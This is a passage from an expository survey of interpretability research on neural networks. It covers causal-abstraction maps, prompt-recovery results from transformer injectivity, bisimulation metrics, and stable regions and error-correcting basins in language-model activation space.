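Testing the map on new inputs is a better defence against memorised answers. The map in the two-bit example is a table with an entry for every swap, and it doesn't cover inputs outside the table. Sutter and colleagues saw this failure in indirect object identification, where a map trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another.

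The new inputs have to differ in the right way, though. Tests on held-out sentences or sums did not expose the maps that reached 100% on random models, or the parasitic carry map. Changing the names exposed the first kind of map because it had no entries for the new names. A parasite feature uses directions that the network really has, so it may keep working on any input where those directions behave as before.

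Geiger and colleagues centre their reply on generalisation. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, any algorithm that some invertible map can find in it, because the map gives control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because a good one should also predict what the network does with new inputs or after further training. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in another currency.

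They also suggest that the maps in the theorem are very hard to learn. In the same-or-different task, this was true of one algorithm, which first copies one of the four inputs. Its scores stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. For the other algorithms, training easily found accurate non-linear maps.

### Using the network's own variables

Geiger and colleagues argue that an algorithm is most likely to predict new behaviour if its variables correspond to parts that are "native" to how the network works. They illustrate this with a circuit for the same-or-different task. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. Another, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs at once, and the circuit outputs D₂.

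An invertible map can leave D₁ alone and replace D₂ with a variable that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, which happens exactly when the second pair matches. In the new coordinates, the circuit seems to check each pair and then compare the results. If it really worked this way, setting "the first pair matches" to 0 without disturbing the second variable would require fixing only one part. Instead, it requires fixing D₁ and also rewiring D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair.

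Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identify exactly which changes of coordinates avoid this problem, assuming that each concept already has its own block of entries. Recoding the entries invertibly within each block and then moving entries to new positions preserves every simpler model built on those blocks, as long as the analyst tracks which entries belong to which concept. Every other invertible change breaks at least one such model.

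In their example, a map replaces x₁ with a bit that is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and leaves x₂ unchanged. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying the second entry into the first, rather than fixing one entry at a constant. The map for the circuit with D₁ and D₂ mixes two variables in almost the same way. The theorem gives a precise rule for harmless recoding, but it doesn't show how to find the blocks in a trained network, which was the original difficulty.

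Removing a proposed variable, as the carry experiment did, is a more direct check of whether the network uses it. The result is clear if performance collapses, but less so if it doesn't. *Parasite Features* lists signs that two directions are unrelated, such as concerning different aspects of language or not interacting in the network, but it gives no general definition. There is therefore no agreed test yet for which variables a network itself uses.

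### When two interpretations are the same

Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that several algorithms can match one network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of the same network. Algorithms that match the same network can conflict. In the two-bit example, the algorithm that stores x₁ and the one that stores x₂ each pass every test with their own map, but they predict different outputs for eight of the twelve swaps. A search problem also has many safe groupings of its states, but these never conflict because they are all finer versions of a single coarsest grouping.

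Two descriptions may also look different but amount to the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) calls two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition depends on what counts as implementing. If any invertible map were allowed, then by the theorem every sufficiently large network that solves a task would implement every algorithm for it, and all those algorithms would be equivalent. Sun and Toneva avoid a similar problem by defining an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail.

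Their method compares two networks without first working out what either one does:

1. Make a variant of each network by altering components that don't contribute to the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged.
2. Check whether each network's activations are more similar to its own variant's than to the other network's. Similarity here means how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other.
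3. Repeat with new variants. If the original networks share an algorithm, their own variants should be closer only about half the time, and the score approaches 1. If their own variants are always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on known algorithms, hand-coding six transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two relied on counting. They made 100 versions of each. Versions of the same algorithm scored high, different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another, and sorting algorithms averaged 0.01 against counting algorithms. The score therefore reflected degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

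They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use the same mechanism, but that the two families use different ones. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, though Pythia-160M scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 medium for reasons that remain unclear. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

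A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar.

The method still relies on linear similarity, so it may classify networks as different even when they represent the same variables, if those representations are curved differently. Researchers must also know which components they can alter safely; otherwise, the variants may no longer carry out the original algorithm.

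## Exact equality and tolerance on continuous states

The theorem that matches any network to any algorithm assumes that different inputs give different activations. Transformers with random weights almost always meet this condition. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that trained ones do too.

Different activations could still produce the same output. But if the outputs always differ too, no two prompts are exactly equivalent, and the claim that some difference between prompts doesn't affect a model's output can at best be approximately true.

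### Why prompts do not share a state

Nikolaou and colleagues show that, with probability 1, certain transformers never give two different prompts the same activation at the last token. In mathematical terms, the function from prompt to last-token activation is *injective*. The result applies to transformers that read from left to right and have a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Their starting weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution. Training can consist of any finite number of gradient descent steps, each of which changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

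A network with a single weight θ shows the idea. Suppose its activation for an input x is θx² − x. The inputs 1 and 2 give θ − 1 and 4θ − 2, which are equal only if θ is exactly 1/3. A random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting that value. The proof extends this reasoning to a whole transformer:

1. Take two different prompts, and let g(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token activations when the network's weights are θ. The operations in a transformer are smooth enough to make g *real-analytic*, which means that near any point it equals a power series.
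2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
3. A single example rules out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, some choice of weights passes that token straight through to the activation. If they differ earlier, some choice makes attention copy the first differing token to the last position.
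4. Random weights therefore have zero probability of giving these two prompts the same activation. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability is also zero for all pairs together.
5. A gradient descent step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot squash a region with volume into a set without volume. The trained weights therefore avoid these exceptional sets too, with probability 1.

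One can still build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them at the first layer). Prompts that differ only in those tokens then give the same activation. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer but lists common practices that its proof does not cover, including clipping weights or gradients and training in low precision. The proof also does not formally cover ReLU, because the function has a kink at zero.

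### Tests on trained models

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed collection of text, making about 5 billion comparisons per layer. They counted two activations as equal if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no equal pair in any model or layer. The table gives the smallest distances for four of the models.

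| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In similar tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found that activations get longer with depth, and that the separation between prompts stays roughly constant after adjusting for this. The growth from layer to layer therefore doesn't mean that later layers separate prompts better.

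Random prompts are mostly very different, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They took the 10 prompts whose activations were closest together and extended each one with every token in the vocabulary in turn. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs of tokens for each of the 10 prompts, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give fewer.

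If every prompt produces different activations, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. SIPIT does this using the activations at all positions in one layer. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, so SIPIT recovers the tokens in order, trying candidates for each one until the activation matches. A 20-token prompt from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 therefore needs at most about a million trials, although there are 50,257²⁰ possible prompts.

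SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, including 10 made of random tokens. It took 28 seconds on average because it used gradients to choose which tokens to try first, while trying them in random order took over an hour. The method also recovered 50 shorter prompts from versions of Mistral and Llama whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits.

An activation can identify its prompt even when the prompt is hard to recover from it. Recovering a prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained a system to do this for 16-token Wikipedia passages, and it recovered the general meaning and fragments of the wording.

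### From different states to different outputs

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extend the theorem from activations to next-token distributions in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. The last steps of a transformer normalize the activation, multiply it by a matrix and apply softmax. These steps are also real-analytic, so the same proof works if at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different distributions. Hu and colleagues sketch such a choice, in which the most probable next token differs between the two prompts.

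Exact equivalence therefore merges no two prompts. A path search in Pac-Man merges all world states in which Pac-Man is in the same position. A transformer given a written description of each world state would almost certainly merge none of them, even if we trained it only to find paths.

This conclusion applies only to swaps at the last layer, where the donor's activation alone determines the prediction. A swap at an earlier layer combines activations from two prompts, and the theorem doesn't cover such mixtures. A similar proof probably works for them, but one would have to find suitable weights in each case.

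Hu and colleagues showed that a seemingly irrelevant difference can affect a model's output. They gave a Qwen model a system prompt (standing instructions) saying that it loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. Someone reading the numbers would have seen no sign of the animal. But the same model predicted new sequences generated this way better with the original system prompt (average loss 0.410) than with the default one (0.516). Their method also used the numbers alone to reconstruct a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

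### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only the activations that prompts produce, which are isolated points in a continuous space. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the components of a transformer are not invertible for arbitrary vectors, and that a language model is invertible only on restricted inputs. For example, in transformers that ignore a constant added to every entry of an activation, each activation has infinitely many exact equivalents, but prompts almost never produce two equivalent activations.

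The proof also treats activations as lists of real numbers, whereas computers store each number with limited precision. Solar Open 2 has more possible 3,727-token prompts than possible activations at 16 bits per number, so some of these prompts must share a last-token activation. A test on 100,000 prompts has no realistic chance of finding such a pair.

Coarser rounding makes collisions easier to find. von Strauss found none among 100,000 texts when he rounded activations to 8 bits, but a modest number when he rounded them to 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. He also derived a safe amount of rounding. If an activation has d entries and we round each to the nearest multiple of δ, no entry moves by more than δ/2, so the whole activation moves by at most √d · δ/2. Two activations cannot meet if each moves less than half the distance between them. If the closest pair is a distance m apart,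 rounding therefore merges nothing when

δ < m / √d.

For the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, m was 0.620 in the sample above and d is 4,096, so steps below about 0.0097 are safe for those prompts.

More important for claims about behaviour is that a difference can exist and have almost no effect. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, uses a standard approximation for the effect of adding a small vector δ to an activation:

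KL divergence ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ.

The Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction. Suppose the activation is a single number h and the output is one of two tokens, the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). At h = 0 both probabilities are 0.5 and F is 0.25. Adding 0.1 to h gives a divergence of about 0.00125, and adding 0.2 gives about 0.005, so halving a small change reduces the divergence to about a quarter. In directions where F is close to zero, even a fairly large change may have very little effect on the output.

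The effects of large changes can be harder to predict. Bell used gradients to find the 128 directions in a middle-layer activation to which the output seemed most sensitive, then removed them. This changed the output by only 0.06 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) in Mistral-7B and 0.20 in Qwen3-14B, while keeping only those directions changed it by 5 to 10 nats. In GPT-2 models, removing the directions changed the output more than keeping only them. Bell doesn't expect the formula to hold for such large changes, and the 128 directions in the bigger models were unstable because they came from only 200 examples. The measurements still show that an activation can lose many dimensions with little effect on the next token.

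### Why a tolerance gives no classes

We could therefore count two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than some *tolerance*. Suppose three activations give the token "left" probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, and the tolerance is 0.05. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, since each pair differs by 0.04. But the first and third differ by 0.08, so they don't match.

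Matching within a tolerance is therefore not transitive. In a corridor, for example, squares 1 and 2 are at most one square apart, and so are squares 2 and 3, but squares 1 and 3 are two apart. Because the relation is not transitive, it doesn't divide the states into equivalence classes, so there is no quotient.

Making the relation transitive, by merging all outputs connected by a chain of matches, is worse. The 25 outputs run from a probability of 0.02 to 0.98 in steps of 0.04, and each matches the next, so they all end up in one class.

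KL divergence has the same problem. If there is only one other token, the divergence is about 0.0032 from the first output to the second and 0.0033 from the second to the third, but 0.0130 from the first to the third, which is twice the sum of the other two. With an ordinary distance, going directly is never longer than going through an intermediate point. Two small divergences therefore limit the total less than two small distances would.

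There are three common ways to deal with this. The first is to divide the outputs into *fixed cells*, such as 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.55 to 0.60, with each boundary value in the upper cell. These cells are true equivalence classes, and no two values in a cell differ by more than the tolerance. But the cells separate 0.549 from 0.551, which are almost identical, while merging 0.50 with 0.54. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. One probability needs 20 cells of this width, while ten numbers between 0 and 1 need 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

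Fixed cells may also violate the condition that merged states lead to merged states. Suppose a state is a single probability, and each step adds 0.02. Then 0.50 and 0.54 start in the same cell but move to 0.52 and 0.56, which are in different cells. Partition refinement would have to split the first cell at 0.53, and further splits would leave cells only 0.01 wide.

*Clustering* places the boundaries according to the data. Given outputs of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, K-means with two clusters can group 0.54 with either of the others, because both options fit equally well. Adding an output of 0.49 to the sample makes K-means group 0.54 with 0.58, while adding 0.59 instead makes it group 0.54 with 0.50. Whether two activations count as equivalent therefore depends on which other activations are in the sample.

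We can also keep the distances between states instead of grouping the states into classes. This avoids arbitrary boundaries but doesn't make the state space smaller.

| Method | Result for 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cells, 0.05 wide | {0.50, 0.54} and {0.58} | separates near-identical outputs at a boundary |
| Two clusters | 0.54 can go with either neighbour | depends on the rest of the sample |
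| Distances | 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08 | merges nothing |

### Bisimulation metrics

A distance between immediate outputs doesn't capture what happens later. Reinforcement learning has a distance that does, called a *bisimulation metric*. For states A and B it is

d(A, B) = max [ |R(A, a) − R(B, a)| + γ · W(A, B, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a. The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is the difference between the next states, reduced by the discount factor γ. To calculate W, imagine the two probability distributions over next states as two piles of sand. W is the lowest cost of reshaping one pile into the other, if moving probability from state u to state v costs d(u, v) per unit. Mathematicians call this the Kantorovich or Wasserstein distance.

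The formula for d is recursive, but a program can set every distance to 0 and apply the formula repeatedly. The distances converge if γ is less than 1. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) explains that two states are a distance of 0 apart when they are bisimilar, and that the distance is designed to limit how much their optimal values can differ. With the formula above, the optimal values differ by at most d.

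Suppose A leads to room X with probability 0.9 and to room Y with probability 0.1, while B leads to them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Neither step earns a reward. X then gives a reward of 5 and Y gives none, so d(X, Y) is 5. Turning one distribution into the other moves 0.1 of the probability over a distance of 5, so W is 0.5. If γ is 0.9, d(A, B) is 0.45, which equals the difference between their values, 4.05 and 3.60. If Y gave a reward of 4.99 instead, d(A, B) would be only 0.0009. An exact bisimulation would separate A from B in both cases.

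Bisimulation metrics developed from work on random processes. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) traces their history from Larsen and Skou's probabilistic version of bisimulation in 1989 to the first metrics a decade later. Ferns (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, presents a version for continuous states. Exact bisimulation is especially fragile on continuous states because a tiny change in a reward can make two equivalent states no longer equivalent, even though the distance between them changes only slightly.

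These distances also provide a standard for evaluating a network's activations. Albers (2020), in *Learning What to Attend to*, trained networks on small grid worlds and measured how closely the distances between their activations correlated with bisimulation distances. By this standard, an ideal network would give bisimilar states the same activation and place other states' activations further apart the more the states' behaviour differed. None of the networks learned this precisely, though some came closer than others. Adding a training objective that rewarded a closer match seemed to make learning faster and more consistent.

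Language models have no rewards, but one could adapt the formula. Let D(X, Y) be the difference between the next-token distributions from two stored states X and Y, and let φ(X, w) be the state after token w. Since the token determines the next state, there is no probability to move, and the distance becomes

d(X, Y) = D(X, Y) + γ · max d(φ(X, w), φ(Y, w)),

where the maximum runs over the next tokens w. Two states are then close only if their outputs stay close whatever text comes next. Calculating this exactly would mean checking every continuation, so in practice researchers can only sample some of them.

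The right discount factor is also unclear, because a difference late in a text can matter as much as one at the start. Setting γ to 1 treats them equally, and the model's maximum length keeps the total finite. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) addresses the general theory of the undiscounted case, which researchers are still developing.

### How small errors grow

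Exact bisimulation needs a check of only one step, because equality carries over to all later steps. Approximate equality doesn't, since each step can add a new error to the old ones. Suppose one step multiplies an existing error ε by at most a and adds at most b. The new error is at most

ε′ = aε + b.

Starting without any error, the limit after n steps is

b · (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹),

which equals n · b when a is 1. With a new error of 0.01 per step, the total can therefore reach 0.5 after 50 steps. If each step shrinks earlier errors, the total levels off, while if each step enlarges them, it grows exponentially.

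| Effect of each step on earlier errors | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 10% (a = 0.9) | 0.065 | 0.099 |
| Leaves them unchanged (a = 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Enlarges them by 10% (a = 1.1) | 0.16 | 11.6 |

These are upper limits, and errors often partly cancel. However, the middle row can be exact for the KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts, because that divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If swapping an activation changes the next-token distribution by an average of 0.01 nats at every position, the divergence for a 50-token text is 0.5 nats. To keep it below 0.05, the average per token must be below 0.001.

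All of this assumes that the tolerance holds at every step. A small difference at the next token doesn't limit the differences at later tokens, as we saw with the histories 10 and 01 in the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit.

### Merging neurons that are nearly the same

Errors also grow from layer to layer within a network. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, calculates a limit on this growth for a method that makes networks smaller. The method groups neurons rather than states. In a plain network of successive layers, two neurons in the same layer can merge if they meet three conditions:

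- They apply the same activation function, such as ReLU.
- They have the same bias, a constant that each neuron adds to its input.
- For every group of neurons in the previous layer, the weights they receive from that group have the same total.

In Prabhakar's example, one neuron receives weights of 1 and 3 from a pair of merged neurons, and another receives weights of 2 and 2. The merged neurons always have the same value x, so both later neurons receive 4x and can merge as well. A single connection with a weight of 4 then replaces the four original connections, and the network's output stays exactly the same for every input.

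As with search states, a coarsest grouping of this kind always exists, and a version of partition refinement finds it. But few neurons in a typical network match exactly, so Prabhakar defines an approximate version in which biases and total weights within a group may differ by up to δ.

The approximate version may have no coarsest grouping, because being within a tolerance isn't transitive. In another of Prabhakar's examples, δ is 0.2 and the network has three hidden neurons. The first receives a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 1.0, so they can merge. The second and third can also merge, but the first and third are too far apart. This gives two groupings of the same size. Combining them would merge all three neurons, which isn't permitted, so there is no coarsest one. The smaller network isn't unique even once a grouping is chosen. If the first two neurons merge, their replacement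 can have a weight of 0.8 or 1.0.

The error limit for one layer has the form aε + b. Here, a is the number of neurons in the previous layer times the largest weight, and b is proportional to δ. (For functions steeper than ReLU, both are larger.) Over k layers, the limit is

b · ((2a)ᵏ − 1) / (2a − 1).

The 2 appears because two neurons that are each within ε of their group's shared value can be up to 2ε apart. The printed theorem has 2/a in the exponent, but the calculation in its proof gives 2a.

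This limit can be far above the actual error. For example, suppose a network has an input of 1 and two hidden ReLU neurons with incoming weights of 0.8 and 1.0. The output neuron adds their values to get 1.8. Merging the two neurons changes the output to either 1.6 or 2.0, an error of 0.2. For this network a is 2 and b is 0.56, so the limit after two layers is 0.56 × 5 = 2.8, which is 14 times the actual error.

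In wide networks the limit quickly becomes useless. With 4,096 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.1, a is about 410, and after three layers the limit is about 672,000 times b. The formula assumes that every weight is as large as the largest one and that all the errors add up in the same direction. Real networks can be much less sensitive, and in some regions of activation space the output barely changes.

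In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, Xiang and Shao (2022) calculate a limit on how much the outputs of a particular network and a smaller version of it can differ. They join the two networks into one that outputs the difference between them, then calculate the range of this output over a chosen set of inputs. They used the method to speed up safety checks on networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

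A small error in either method means that the smaller network gives nearly the same output as the original for every input covered, but not that the network treats any two of those inputs alike. The range of possible outputs is also hard to calculate for large networks, as Prabhakar notes, so these guarantees are currently more practical for small control networks than for language models.

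## Regions of activation space where the output barely changes

Matching outputs within a tolerance doesn't give equivalence classes, because many small differences can add up to a large one. This would matter less if a network's outputs fell into groups separated by gaps wider than the tolerance, because a chain of near-matches couldn't cross from one group to the next. Experiments since 2024 suggest that trained language models partly behave this way. In some regions of activation space, moving the activation barely changes the output, while at the boundaries a small move changes it greatly.

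### A straight line between two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last-token activations of two prompts, A and B, after a model's first layer. They then ran the model on the first prompt with A replaced by

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the model runs normally, and at α = 1 the replacement is an ordinary swap. At each step they measured how far the final-layer activation had moved from its normal value, as a share of the distance at α = 1.

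A toy network shows two shapes the resulting curve can take. Suppose the activation is a single number h that moves from −1 to 1, and the output is the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏʰ), where k sets how steeply the output changes with h.

| Share of the way from A to B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total change, k = 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Share of the total change, k = 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 |

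With k = 1, the output changes almost in proportion to the distance moved. With k = 10, it stays nearly constant at first, jumps in the middle, and then levels off.

Janiak and colleagues found both shapes in Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model. One pair of prompts began with "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with "very" or "in". This pair and two other dissimilar pairs gave flat stretches separated by a sharp jump. Three similar pairs, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. They concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy different *stable regions*, while similar prompts probably share one.

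They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical curve had a sharper jump in larger models. It was almost straight before training and grew sharper during training, though the sharpness levelled off earlier in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion. They also coloured each point in two-dimensional slices of activation space according to which of three prompts' outputs it most closely reproduced. During training, smooth colour gradients became solid patches, and some patches seemed to split. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

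The evidence that similar prompts share a region is weaker than the evidence for jumps. Every curve ends at 1 because it shows relative change, so a straight line doesn't mean that the total change was small. Untrained networks also give straight lines, but there the researchers took them to mean that there were no regions. Similar and dissimilar pairs behaved more alike in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, these models may have smaller regions.

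### Polytopes

A network of ReLU neurons divides activation space into *polytopes*, which are sets of activations with the same pattern of active and inactive neurons. Within a polytope, each neuron either always outputs 0 or always passes on its input, so the whole network is a linear function.

The network with output max(0, h₁ + h₂) has two polytopes, one on each side of the line h₁ + h₂ = 0. On the negative side, the output is always 0, so this polytope is also an equivalence class. On the positive side, the output varies with h₁ + h₂. The formula for the output changes at a polytope boundary, but the output itself may not change noticeably.

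Janiak and colleagues compared polytopes with stable regions in Qwen2-0.5B. This model uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, so they compared the signs of its *gates*, the numbers that control how much of a signal passes through a feed-forward layer, at the two ends of a line between two prompts' activations. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, although the output usually jumped only once along the line. The line probably crosses more polytope boundaries than this, because the count omits the other layers and any gate that switched back. Grouping activations by polytope would therefore separate many that give nearly the same output. The researchers did not measure the size of stable regions, so this evidence about it is indirect.

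### Basins around natural activations

A straight line between two activations passes through shorter ones. If two activations have length 10 and are at right angles, their midpoint has a length of only about 7.1. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, avoided this by moving activations along circles. For an activation x of length r and a direction u of length 1 at right angles to it, the circle is

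γ(θ) = cos θ · x + r · sin θ · u.

The researchers passed points on a circle of activations through several layers and measured how fast the result moved as the angle θ increased. Where it moves slowly, the layers bring neighbouring activations closer together relative to the rest of the circle. They call such a stretch of the circle a *basin*.

Natural activations, meaning those produced by ordinary text, lay in basins. When a circle passed through two of them, a stretch of fast movement usually formed a barrier between them. The researchers compared these pairs with synthetic activations, which they either drew from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones or made by shuffling each entry separately among the natural activations. Two synthetic activations generally shared a basin, with no barrier between them.

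Barrier height alone distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones, with scores from 0.938 to 0.996 across Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, so guessing would give 0.5. It doesn't measure how completely a barrier separates two activations. The difference appeared only over several layers, and a single layer moved natural and synthetic activations in much the same way.

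Some basins matched recognisable behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals tended to lie in one basin and those from helpful answers in another. When the model was asked why the sky is blue, moving only the first activation of its response into the refusal basin made it refuse to answer. The activations for the following tokens also tended to fall in that basin. English, Chinese and Greek text each had a basin in Llama 3.1 8B, and the English one was the largest.

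Finlayson and colleagues then used the basins to make a model switch from English to Chinese. The usual method adds the same vector to every activation. They instead chose the vector's strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the next token was Chinese, and how often it was clearly in another language. The last row is an upper limit, found by trying different strengths on each test case and keeping the best.

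| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Other language, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Other language, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen from the basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best for each case | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

On general web text, the basin method gave 19% fewer tokens in other languages and 4% more Chinese tokens than tuned steering. On Wikipedia the gains were about one percentage point or less. The method locates the basin without looking at the model's predictions, so the improvement is evidence that basins are related to behaviour. The gap to the last row shows that the slowest point is often not the best place to put the activation.

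### How later layers correct a change

One explanation for flat stretches is that later layers undo small changes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers' updates pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This pattern emerged only later in pretraining.

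The researchers scaled one layer's update up or down to test whether the next layer responds to it. The next layer counteracted larger updates more strongly. When they removed the update, the next layer sometimes added part of it back.

The correction affects some directions and not others. If the next layer responds to a small change Δ by adding λΔ, the change that remains is

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ.

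For the strongest directions in the earlier layer's update, λ clustered around −1, which cancels the change, and around 0.5, which enlarges it by half. The limit on error growth, ε′ = aε + b, uses the same factor a for every direction. Here a would be close to 0 in some directions and 1.5 in others, so whether an error dies out depends on its direction as well as its size.

This mechanism alone probably doesn't account for stable regions. Patrawala and colleagues found it in Gemma but not in GPT-2 or Phi, while Janiak and colleagues found stable regions in GPT and Phi models but not in Gemma. Finlayson and colleagues report a slower correction. Natural activations get moderately longer as they pass through the layers, while synthetic ones often shrink at first, then gradually come to grow at the normal rate.

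Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how the width of a flat stretch depends on direction. They rotated activations at an early layer until the change near the end of the network exceeded a threshold. Some of their directions had a recognisable meaning, such as the average difference between sentences about men and sentences about women. They described the point at which a mixture of two directions exceeds the threshold by

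(s/s₁)ᵖ + (t/t₁)ᵖ = 1,

where s and t are the amounts moved in the two directions, and s₁ and t₁ are the amounts needed when moving in only one of them. If p is 2, only the overall size of the change matters once each direction has been rescaled by its own threshold. If p is larger, a mixture has to go further than either direction alone.

The median p was 2.3 for pairs of meaningful directions and about 2.0 for random ones. The difference is consistent but small. By the formula, an equal mixture has to go about 5% further when p is 2.3 than when it is 2. The result held in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, so the earlier exception for Gemma may depend on the model version or the measurement method.

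Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the flat stretches as error correction that suppresses noise while preserving meaningful features. They also give other possible causes, such as general robustness acquired in training, or layers that return activations to a curved surface on which natural activations lie. Whatever the cause, distance alone isn't enough to tell whether two activations belong to the same region.

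### Why stable regions are not equivalence classes

All outputs in an equivalence class must be equal, whereas in a stable region they need only change slowly. In the toy network with k = 10, the output probability rises from about 0.005% to 0.7% over the first quarter of the line, so the outcome becomes more than 100 times as likely even though the curve looks flat. Between similar prompts, the curve is nearly straight. The output changes gradually all the way from one prompt to the other, so there may be no sharp change at which to end a class.

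A sharp jump on one line doesn't prove there is a gap either. If A and B produce different outputs, the output has to change somewhere on any path between them. It might change abruptly on the straight line but gradually on a detour through other dimensions. The slices have the same limitation, because they show only two of the 4,096 dimensions in OLMo-7B. Patches that look separate in a slice could be connected through the other dimensions, just as a flat cut through a ring can produce two separate patches.

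The boundaries also depend on the layer. When Janiak and colleagues made the replacement after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the jump remained but was smoother. The boundaries depend on the prompt too, because the activations at earlier positions stay in place and influence the output. In some of their experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed the preceding text, leaving only a start-of-sequence marker. They expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts.

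Janiak and colleagues also measured only the effect on the next token, so two activations in the same stable region could still lead to different text later. To treat a region as a class of equivalent activations, researchers would need to swap natural activations within it across many prompts and continuations and check that the text stays the same.

### Activations that no input produces

Most points on these lines and circles don't correspond to any prompt, and neither do many of the activations researchers construct to test what a network uses. Suppose the natural activations of one class fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

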